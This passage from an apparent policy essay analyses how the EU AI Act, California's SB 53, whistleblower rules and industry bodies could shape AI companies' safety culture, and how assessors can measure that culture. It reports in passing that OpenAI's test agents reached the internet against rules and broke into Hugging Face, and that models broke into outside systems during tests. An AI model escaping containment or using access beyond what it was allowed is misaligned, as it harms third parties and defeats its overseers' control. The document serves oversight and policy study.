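A legislature can require a company to look for danger, even though nobody can order its staff to care about it. According to Nemko Digital, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons among those risks.

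A company can show that it meets these duties by following the Code of Practice, which includes provisions on responsibility and risk culture. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it, so it must show compliance by other adequate means. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signatory that breaks the Code does not automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest way to prove compliance. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Code's "healthy risk culture" therefore has some indirect legal force.

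The duties took effect in August 2025, but Tech Policy Press notes that the Commission had to wait a year before it could investigate, order corrections or impose fines. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, as a last resort, order a company to withdraw the model from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €40 billion could have to pay up to €1.2 billion.

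California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a frontier safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. A launch like Grok 4's, which had no such report, would now break the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

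In the earlier worked example, a safety feature cost $200 million but was worth only $50 million to a company that ignored other people's losses, a gap of $150 million. A $1 million penalty would close less than 1 per cent of that gap, even if the company was sure to pay it. The €1.2 billion fine would close all of it if the company saw at least a one-in-eight chance of having to pay. This calculation treats euros and dollars as equal and assumes that leaving out the feature broke the Act.

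SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable, which is a cleverer feature than its fines. The first public dispute over this came within weeks of the law taking effect, when the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated both the law and its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's defence depended on how to interpret one condition in the framework it had written.

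That defence points to a problem with the law. If breaking a promise is illegal, a company is safer making a vague promise than a precise one, and safest making none. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training in the month after SB 53 took effect. No public evidence connects the decision to the law, but any lawyer reviewing the old wording would have had grounds to object to it. The EU's approach is less prone to this problem because people outside the companies led the drafting of the Code and set minimum requirements for frameworks.

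### Protecting people who speak up

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has violated SB 53. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, and the company can't use a contract to stop them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with directors at least quarterly.

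The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of the most serious incidents. An ordinary engineer who notices an odd log entry may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects anyone who reports a suspected breach of the law, but it may not protect someone who reports work that is dangerous and legal.

OpenAI's dismissals of the three safety researchers show another gap. All three probably had the kind of job SB 53 covers. But Korbak's dispute concerned his contact with METR, and Balesni's concerned what he had shared with other companies. Neither kind of recipient is on California's list. Wang's case did not involve a report. On the facts they have described, any of them would find SB 53 hard to use. A legislature could close part of the gap by protecting good-faith disclosures to any evaluator the company has given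 access.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office opened an anonymous online channel in November 2025. However, the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it may be little help to someone employed in San Francisco.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The act has no whistleblower section, but the state's labour law already protects people who report a substantial danger to public safety. Its main addition is a 72-hour deadline for developers to report a safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

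The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California recognises four kinds, and three of them require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The break-in at Hugging Face involved none of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could say its agents were taking a hacking test, but a regulator could reply that nobody designed the test to make them evade OpenAI. It is therefore uncertain whether California law required OpenAI to report the break-in, one of the most serious known failures of its kind.

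After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI concluded that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory reporting, a power to investigate serious incidents, and a better view of internal deployment.

However, an AI company that must report to an attorney general gives evidence to the official who can sue it, so its lawyers will want to approve every line. Reporting to an enforcer may be right for a serious incident. For near misses, a legislature would probably learn more by having companies report to a body with no power to penalise them, as pilots do when they report to NASA.

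### Why the law may not reach internal testing

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development work on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. This exemption protects ordinary research, but lawyers argue that it also covers the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). People familiar with the Commission's thinking disagree, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

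The plainer reading of the exemption favors the companies. It explicitly mentions testing, and the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was not on sale. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and these agents got out by accident.

The Commission can respond that providers must assess severe risks from a model's development as well as its use, and that this duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also ends once a model reaches the market. Tech Policy Press describes the agent that attacked Hugging Face as running on two OpenAI models, so it matters whether either model was already available in Europe, as it does for the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents.

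The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a law that applied only from release would miss the period when outsiders see least. But judges may prefer the plainer wording.

California has no such exemption for internal use. Large developers must cover internal use in their frameworks and send the state a summary of its risks, normally every three months. The weakness is that the company writes the summary. If OpenAI's managers did not know in June what their agents were doing, the state would not have learned it from their summary either.

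The EU has begun to use its regulatory powers. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but Constantin reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January.

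Such investigations could settle whether the duty to assess risk covers tests of an unreleased model, and whether the Commission may fine a company for what it did in July, when the duties applied but the power to fine did not yet exist. A decision would also give developers, including those never investigated, an official view of what counts as adequate containment.

They may also uncover facts, such as who at OpenAI knew about the forbidden internet access in May. The Commission has a better chance than a journalist of learning this because it can fine a company for giving misleading answers. A final answer on the exemption could take years, because the companies can appeal to the EU's courts. Politics may add to the delay. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American business.

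### Removing the penalty for caution

A safety feature puts a company at less of a disadvantage when a rule requires it of every rival. Companies can also try to bind one another to shared standards. In the best-known attempt, America's nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, to set standards and inspect its members.

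About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each plant. The public doesn't see the grades, but the industry's chief executives do, and they meet every year, so a poor grade is embarrassing in front of peers. It can also cost money, because the industry's insurer takes the grades into account.

The average American reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules over the same years, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

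At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from INPO worked only after the regulator, the NRC, had stepped in. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO criticised the plant's owner for years and achieved little. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors bluntly that their management had failed, and the top executives left.

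AI companies would find INPO hard to copy. In the 1980s most American utilities had a regional monopoly, so a manager who helped another plant lost no customers. The utilities also shared one another's losses, because federal law requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than its owner's insurance covers. An AI company may gain customers from a rival's accident. A legislature that wanted an INPO for AI could begin by making developers share the cost of one another's disasters.

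It would also need to supply the regulator. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The White House was considering making the commitments binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine). Until it does, the accord resembles INPO without the NRC. If the companies agreed among themselves to slow down, they might break competition law, so they may need a legislature to permit a slowdown as well as press for one.

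### When safety becomes paperwork

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had let the owner postpone the inspection that would have found the damage. The agency's inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had influenced that decision.

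The NRC focused more on safety culture after that, and in 2011 it published a policy statement about it. The statement lists nine traits, including a questioning attitude and an environment in which people can raise concerns. It applies to everyone the NRC regulates, but it is not a rule, so the NRC can't fine a plant for lacking one of these traits.

The NRC was probably wise not to make the traits compulsory. Every plant would have had to prove that it had them, and the easiest way to prove a questioning attitude would have been to file signed forms recording that someone had asked a question. The NRC instead reserves its penalties for conduct. A separate, binding rule forbids operators to retaliate against workers who raise safety concerns. The agency can also respond to what its inspectors hear. In 2016 it wrote to the owner of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee to demand a corrective plan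 because control-room operators there did not feel free to speak up.

Aviation offers a worse example. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, because it lacks the staff and often the expertise. For Boeing's 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 parts of the certification plan early on, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

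The Boeing 737 MAX had a new automatic system, MCAS, that could push the nose down. Boeing made the system much more powerful during development, but a single faulty sensor could still trigger it. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who were deciding how much training airline crews would need. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

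Boeing had the approvals it needed. But in a 2016 company survey, which a House of Representatives committee later published, 39 per cent of the responding employees who did the FAA's work reported possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA relied on Boeing's culture without measuring it, so a weakness inside the company also disabled the FAA's oversight.

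Congress banned undue pressure on these employees in 2020. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them, particularly through pay. A law that changes whom engineers report to may still leave their managers in control of their pay rises.

Governments know even less about frontier AI than the FAA knew about aircraft, so they will be tempted to delegate in the same way. A regulator would repeat the FAA's mistake if it relied on developers' own test reports or on evaluators the developers could dismiss.

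### Voluntary access and export controls in the United States

US federal oversight of AI was formally voluntary in 2026. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, an executive order of 2 June asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, and Just Security argued that it could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

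Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Brennan Center (2026) called the move a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. In practice the public lost access to the models until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the restriction.

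The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this licensing in all but name. The Center is a left-leaning think tank critical of the president, but the diagnosis is not partisan, since the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the June order as an involuntary system of prior approval. A White House official denied it, telling CNBC that the administration does not provide approvals for private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

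The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the public still did not know in October which models it covered. An unpublished framework is a poor basis for a safety culture. Nobody can train staff to follow secret rules, and an engineer cannot point to them when a manager wants to skip a test, so companies learn to guess what officials want instead.

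The government's treatment of Anthropic may have discouraged other companies from disclosing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic disclosed in April how well Mythos could hack, and by June it had faced a harsher intervention than any other developer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was pursuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. If other companies share that suspicion, they have a reason to withhold their own warnings. But the motive is unproven, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the controls may have been legitimate.

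The larger weakness is that the government was reviewing releases. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. Three days later, OpenAI's test agents began breaking into Hugging Face, which no review of a product launch would have caught.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a federal law that would reach inside the companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a general pause but sets out five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

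- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or deployed one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test the models. The government could block releases, internal deployment and training itself.
- Evaluators working inside every frontier company would have roughly the access of an employee.
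- A waiting period would apply before a much stronger model could help to build its successors.
- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training would apply long before release, at a stage where the AI Act's reach is uncertain and the United States has had no oversight in practice. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for using this power, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive" decisions, and Anthropic had reason to ask for one after the events of June.

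He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would not let companies escape lawsuits merely by complying. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points. They matter for culture because a company has little reason to go beyond filing the right forms if doing so protects it from lawsuits.

Anthropic now waits 14 days before a new model may do research on improving its successors. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic is therefore willing to wait alone for about a fifth of the time it would accept if every company had to wait. The decision rule predicts this gap for a company that gives some weight to other people and fears losing ground, though critics can also call it hypocrisy.

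David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning a powerful company was shaping the rules to suit itself. He argued that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, but the many businesses that build small custom models could not.

Fixed compliance costs do fall more heavily on smaller companies. A cost of $50 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion and half the revenue of one earning $100 million. But Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, and a law can exempt everybody else. Under California's revenue threshold of $500 million, the same cost could not exceed a tenth of a covered company's revenue. VandeHei and Allen reply instead that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. This reply weakens the defence,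 because a law that covered those models would impose the burden Sacks describes.

A speed limit on AI development could also help the leading company by preserving its lead, however much compliance costs. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei acknowledged in that essay that Anthropic's support for regulation draws accusations of regulatory capture.

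His motives are unknowable, so the content of the plan is better evidence. The plan would let the government halt Anthropic's own training, and it was proposed less than six months after the government took Anthropic's models off the market. A company that wanted only to hold back its rivals could have proposed a plan with much less risk to itself. Still, a legislature should not let any developer draft the details. Who appoints and pays the evaluators will determine whether they act more like the NRC at Peach Bottom or like Boeing's employees.

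Sacks's alternative makes safety depend on company culture alone. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that in September Sacks left safety to the developers and called the public's fear a "panic". Congress had passed no new law by early December. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass.

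### Can the law reach a company that does not care?

Volkswagen's conduct seems to support Manheim's claim that companies that don't care about safety will avoid regulation or make it useless. Its diesel cars had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions only while a test was running.

In 2014, researchers in the United States measured emissions from Volkswagen cars on the road and found far more pollution than laboratory tests had shown. Regulators investigated, and the company admitted to cheating in 2015. The scandal cost it more than €30 billion. The EU then added road tests. By measuring what came out of the exhaust, regulators made cheating much harder, even though Volkswagen had not come to care about clean air.

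Peach Bottom also counts against a strong version of Manheim's claim, since a regulator forced change on managers who had ignored years of polite criticism. The 737 MAX supports him, because the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing itself. His claim therefore holds best where regulators depend on the company for information, and is too pessimistic where they can observe the result themselves.

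The effect of a legal duty on an AI company depends largely on whether outsiders can check compliance. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a system card, so a legislature can force even a careless company to publish one. But outsiders can't see whether testers stopped looking when the results became inconvenient, so a careless company can satisfy a duty to test thoroughly with a well-written document. Outside evaluators can check some of what is otherwise hidden, provided the company can't choose what they see.

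Manheim's claim also treats a company as one person. Even if a developer's executives care only about the launch date, some of its employees will care about other things, and some of those employees will know which tests were cut short. Regulators most need to hear from them, but under present law an engineer outside the safety team who reports something that isn't illegal may have no protection.

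## How to assess a company's safety culture

Employees know which tests their company cut short, but a board member, regulator or evaluator has to find out some other way. Assessing the company's safety culture can help, but it takes weeks of work, and in older industries measured culture predicts accidents, though weakly.

### Does measured culture predict accidents?

Most of the evidence comes from surveys of safety climate. Researchers correlate the survey results with injuries, on a scale from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that workplaces with a better climate tend to have fewer injuries, and zero means there is no link.

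*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies. The correlation between safety climate and accidents or injuries was −0.39 for whole work groups and organisations, based on 13 results covering 421 groups. The correlation between individuals' own opinions of the climate and their own injuries was only −0.14, based on 27 results covering 27,639 people. The group figure matters more here because culture is shared. If climate and injuries both followed a bell curve, a group with an above-average climate would have about a 63 per cent chance of a better-than-average injury record, compared with 50 per cent if there were no link.

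Part of this link probably arises because injuries worsen the safety climate. Someone who has just seen a colleague lose a finger will think less of the company's procedures. Most of the 90 studies measured injuries and climate at about the same time, so they could not separate this effect from the effect of climate on injuries.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, sorted studies by whether they measured safety climate or injuries first. Climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries, in 11 results with a combined sample of about 450. Injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with later climate, in 10 results with a combined sample of 251. Past injuries therefore predict what staff will say about safety at least as well as what staff say predicts future injuries. With a correlation of −0.24, the 63 per cent chance falls to 58 per cent. The results also varied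 so much that climate may not predict injuries at all in some workplaces.

Safety climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, so an AI company that has replaced its models and half its managers since its last climate survey needs a new one. The most dependable predictor of injuries was whether staff thought management was committed to safety, with a correlation of −0.30.

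Nuclear power is a closer comparison than factories and building sites. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) surveyed 2,876 people at 63 nuclear sites, 97 per cent of those in America, in the summer of 2010. It compared each site's average survey score with 11 measures of the site's performance that year and the next. The table gives six of these measures, with an asterisk marking results that chance could plausibly explain.

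| Measure | Correlation with culture score, 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Staff complaints to the regulator | −0.21* | −0.36 |
| Inspectors' findings about failure to spot and fix problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Harmful events due to human error | −0.36 | −0.22* |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11* | −0.31 |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01* | −0.25* |

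A year later, seven of the 11 measures had a statistically significant link with the culture score. This is probably the best evidence that a survey can reveal something about a complex, hazardous operation before problems occur. It doesn't fully rule out reverse causation, because a plant that was struggling in 2010 may have continued to struggle. Inspectors who sense a poor culture may also look harder and find more problems. The link with shutdowns is more convincing, because an inspector's opinion of the staff doesn't affect whether a reactor trips.

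### Why injuries are a poor guide to catastrophes

The last row of the table shows a problem with relying on injury studies, since a plant can be good at preventing falls from ladders but bad at keeping its reactor safe. In 2010 the culture score had no link with workplace accidents, although it was linked to shutdowns and human errors.

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig is an example. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work. That evening the well blew out, killing 11 people.

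Nuclear meltdowns are too rare for anyone to correlate them with safety culture. Morrow and colleagues used smaller, more frequent events, which makes sense only if small and large failures share some causes. An undated review for the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, had found more evidence linking culture to safe operation in chemical plants than in nuclear plants, and concluded that researchers still had to identify reliable indicators.

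This evidence applies even less directly to AI. Injury studies measure harm to the workers who answer the survey, whereas a dangerous model would mostly harm people outside the company. There are also perhaps only a dozen companies to study, and a researcher would need about 105 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.27 between culture and some measure of AI incidents.

An assessor should use a culture score to decide where to look next, not to estimate the probability of disaster. This suggests starting with published documents, then moving to an anonymous survey, interviews, records of conduct and finally outside observers. The documents contain the company's promises, the survey shows which teams doubt them, and the interviews help the assessor choose which records to request. Someone with no access to the company can only read the published documents and examine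 some of the records of conduct.

### Published documents

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of the criteria concern culture. Each criterion has a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, where 10 per cent means the framework barely mentions the subject. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent.

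| Criterion | What the scorers looked for | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | A clear commitment by leaders to managing risk | Amazon, Anthropic, G42 and xAI 50%, Google DeepMind and Meta 10% |
| Risk culture | Habits that keep staff alert to risk, such as training and drills | NVIDIA 75%, Anthropic and xAI 50%, eight of the 12 companies 10% or lower |
| Speaking up | Anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation | Anthropic and G42 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, OpenAI 25% |

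The result for risk culture is poor, but it is based on what companies wrote. NVIDIA scored 75 per cent for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic scored 50 per cent for compulsory training in information security, which is a rather narrow part of safety culture. xAI also scored 50 per cent, partly for saying that it might survey its employees, which seems generous because the survey might never take place.

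Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that xAI's framework promised to share test results but the company then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company may also do more than it publishes. Two other details affect the ranking: SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues work, helped G42 write its framework, and they scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

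A company could do well on this test without changing its behaviour. In a week, a competent lawyer could rewrite its framework to include the best passage on each point from its rivals' frameworks, and it would then score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18.

The promises in a company's safety framework are more useful to an assessor than its tone. The assessor lists each commitment, with its date and the person responsible, if it is specific enough to check, such as a promise of two safety drills a year rather than "We take safety seriously." Comparing the list with the EU Code's indicators of a healthy risk culture shows what is missing. The assessor also keeps old versions of the framework, because companies seldom draw attention to promises they have dropped.

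### Ratings and indexes

Companies find it harder to earn a good rating through careful drafting when the rating also uses evidence beyond their documents. The best-known rating of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Governance and accountability is the area closest to culture. Grades there ranged from B to F, and four companies got an F, the Future of Life Institute reported.

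The index is most informative where it disagrees with a company's documents. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, although the company scored 75 per cent for speaking up in the framework study.

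A safety index can't include evidence that no outsider has seen. The Future of Life Institute's index, which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. That ranking gave readers no warning that one of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet against the rules a week before the cutoff, or that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face five weeks after it. The institute did sensibly advise OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use instead of afterwards.

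Averaging the experts' grades also makes the result hard to interpret. Each expert chose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a C might mean that the experts all thought the company was mediocre or that they disagreed. A company can also raise its grade by publishing more. The institute lists improvements that need only modest effort, and an executive who wants a better grade quickly may choose those over improvements that would delay a product.

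### An anonymous survey

A company-wide survey result can hide differences between teams. Suppose 400 people at an AI company answer an anonymous survey, and 85 per cent say they feel able to raise a safety concern. The board would probably be pleased, but the other 60 people could be concentrated in a few teams, which the results by team would show.

| Group | Respondents | Feel able to raise a concern | Share |
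|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| Everyone else | 360 | 318 | 88% |
| Whole company | 400 | 340 | 85% |

Nearly half of the people most likely to notice a danger don't feel able to mention it. This barely shows in the company average because the safety team is only a tenth of the respondents. If its members had answered like everybody else, the company's figure would have been 88 per cent, only three points higher, a difference too small to worry most boards. Chance is an implausible explanation for the safety team's result. If each member had been as likely to agree as other staff, about 35 of the 40 would have agreed, and a result as low as 22 would almost never happen.

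The two groups may also mean different things by the same answer. An accountant who feels able to raise a safety concern may never have had one. A better survey would start with whether people had a concern in the past six months, then cover whether they reported it and what happened next. People find it harder to give a polite but inaccurate answer about events than about feelings.

A survey can't distinguish a good company from a bad one if everyone scores well on it. In the nuclear survey, staff overwhelmingly agreed with statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and this group of questions averaged 6.5 out of 7. The answers had little connection with how well a plant ran. Questions about management's commitment, such as whether people get rewards for reporting problems, had the lowest average, 5.1, but the answers were a much better predictor of how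 well a plant ran.

Surveys should keep questions about how dangerous the work is separate from the other questions. Beus and colleagues note that firefighting is risky however well the managers behave, and that surveys that mixed the two subjects produced misleadingly strong links with past injuries. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company who thinks AI may kill everyone could still have an excellent manager.

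People who don't reply can also skew the result. Morrow and colleagues had a response rate of 48 per cent, which is respectable for such a survey. If the 400 people in the example came from a workforce of 800, the true share who feel able to speak up could be anywhere from 42.5 to 92.5 per cent, depending on how the other 400 would have answered. Frightened people may be especially unwilling to answer a survey from the human resources department. An outside body should therefore run the survey, keep the raw answers and refuse to report on any group smaller than about ten.

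Managers can improve the survey figures without making anyone safer. They can hold the survey the week after bonuses, tell staff how much a good result would help the company, or show the board only the average. The figures also improve when the people who complain leave, even though no one's opinion has changed.

### Interviews

A survey can show that 18 people on the safety team don't feel able to speak up, but not why. They may fear for their jobs, or they may have reported six concerns and never had a reply. These problems need different remedies, and an interviewer can usually tell them apart in an hour's conversation.

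The assessor should choose whom to interview, partly at random from the full staff list and partly from the teams with the worst survey results. The assessor should also interview contractors, people who have recently left, and engineers on night shifts, who may be the only people working when something goes wrong.

An assessor learns more by asking "What happened the last time a test result worried you?" than "Do you have a good safety culture?", because a question about a specific event calls for names and dates rather than generalities. The assessor can then ask the same question separately of the engineer, the engineer's manager and the executive who monitors risk. If the engineer describes a serious problem that the executive has never heard of, the assessor has learned more than a large survey would reveal. At OpenAI in July 2026, such interviews might have connected the leaders who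 were repairing the damage with the team that had seen agents reaching the internet in May, which the leaders did not know about.

It also helps to ask managers when they last gave up something they wanted for the sake of safety. A manager who can't think of an example may have been lucky enough never to face that choice, but their commitment to safety is untested.

Companies can prepare for interviews by offering a list of helpful volunteers, sending a lawyer to sit in, or reminding everyone of their confidentiality agreements the day before. Coached staff tend to use the same phrases, so repeated phrasing is a warning sign. Fluent people also make a better impression than awkward ones, so a company whose staff are articulate and have read a lot about safety may seem to have a better safety culture than it does.

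### Records of conduct

Records are harder to fake because a company usually has to give something up to get good results. They can still be faked, so each of the four measures below needs a second check.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How a company could look good without being safe |
|---|---|---|
| Resources delivered | Chips, staff and money the safety teams received each quarter, divided by what leaders promised | Hand over the oldest chips, or relabel product work as safety work |
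| Time from concern to decision | Days from the first report to a decision with reasons, including concerns still open | Close concerns quickly with "no action", or start the clock late |
| Launches delayed | Launches that a safety objection postponed or stopped, out of all launches | Announce an unrealistic date, then present the inevitable delay as caution |
| Near misses reported | Reports per 100 staff, and the share that led to a change | Set a quota, and collect hundreds of trivial reports |

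The first measure would have shown within a few months that OpenAI wasn't keeping its superalignment pledge, if outsiders had been able to see who was using the chips. It works only if the company defines its terms when it makes the promise. "A fifth of our computing power" could refer to this year's chips or next year's, and to the chip time the team requested or the time it received.

The average time a company takes to settle safety concerns can be as misleading as an average survey score. Suppose a company has settled nine concerns in three days each and left a tenth open for 200 days. If it counts only settled concerns, its average is three days, which leaves out the tenth, and that may be the one that would delay a launch. The assessor should ask for the slowest cases first and read them in full.

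Launch delays are hard to interpret, because a company that never postpones anything may be reckless or may schedule enough time for testing. The important question is whether an objection from safety staff has ever changed a date that executives cared about. If they objected to six launches in two years and all six went ahead on schedule, the company needs a very good explanation.

Near-miss reports are the easiest to misread, because a low number can mean either that little goes wrong or that people are afraid to report it. Beus and colleagues cite an official US audit suggesting that workers fail to report up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear being disciplined or losing bonuses for a clean record. An AI company that paid managers for low incident counts would probably get few reports.

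Where the reports go also matters. A rise in internal reports is often good news, as it was at British Airways, but a sharp rise in complaints to an outside authority may mean that staff have given up on the internal channel. Among the nuclear plants, those whose staff had a more questioning attitude tended to have fewer complaints to the regulator a year later (a correlation of −0.48), presumably because staff got answers internally.

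An assessor can read a random sample of the files instead of all of them. If a company has mishandled one concern in five, a sample of ten has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one that was mishandled. Because a sample can't include concerns that nobody wrote down, the assessor should also search the records for incidents that staff described in interviews, and treat a missing incident as more worrying than one that was handled slowly.

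### Outside observers

The earlier steps depend on what the company provides when asked, but observers who visit regularly can notice things nobody thought to ask about. The nuclear industry has the most experience with such visits. The NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors* explains that after a corroded reactor lid was found at Davis-Besse, the regulator changed its routine inspections so that they could detect weaknesses in culture.

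Morrow and colleagues report that, at the time of their study, inspectors who found a fault could also record its underlying cause. If a worker had done maintenance without an approved work order, for example, the inspector might attribute it to poor control of work across the plant. Four or more findings with the same cause within 12 months counted as a theme. The regulator then asked whether the plant was doing enough about it, and raised a formal issue if it was not. Inspectors only had to notice that a cause kept recurring, without judging anyone's values.

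Evaluators inside AI companies could use this method almost unchanged. An evaluator at OpenAI could have recorded the company's three missed chances to prevent the Hugging Face break-in under one heading, such as "warning did not lead to action". The slow shutdown that David Robinson described would have been a fourth entry. An AI company may need a limit below four, since its mistakes can follow one another within weeks.

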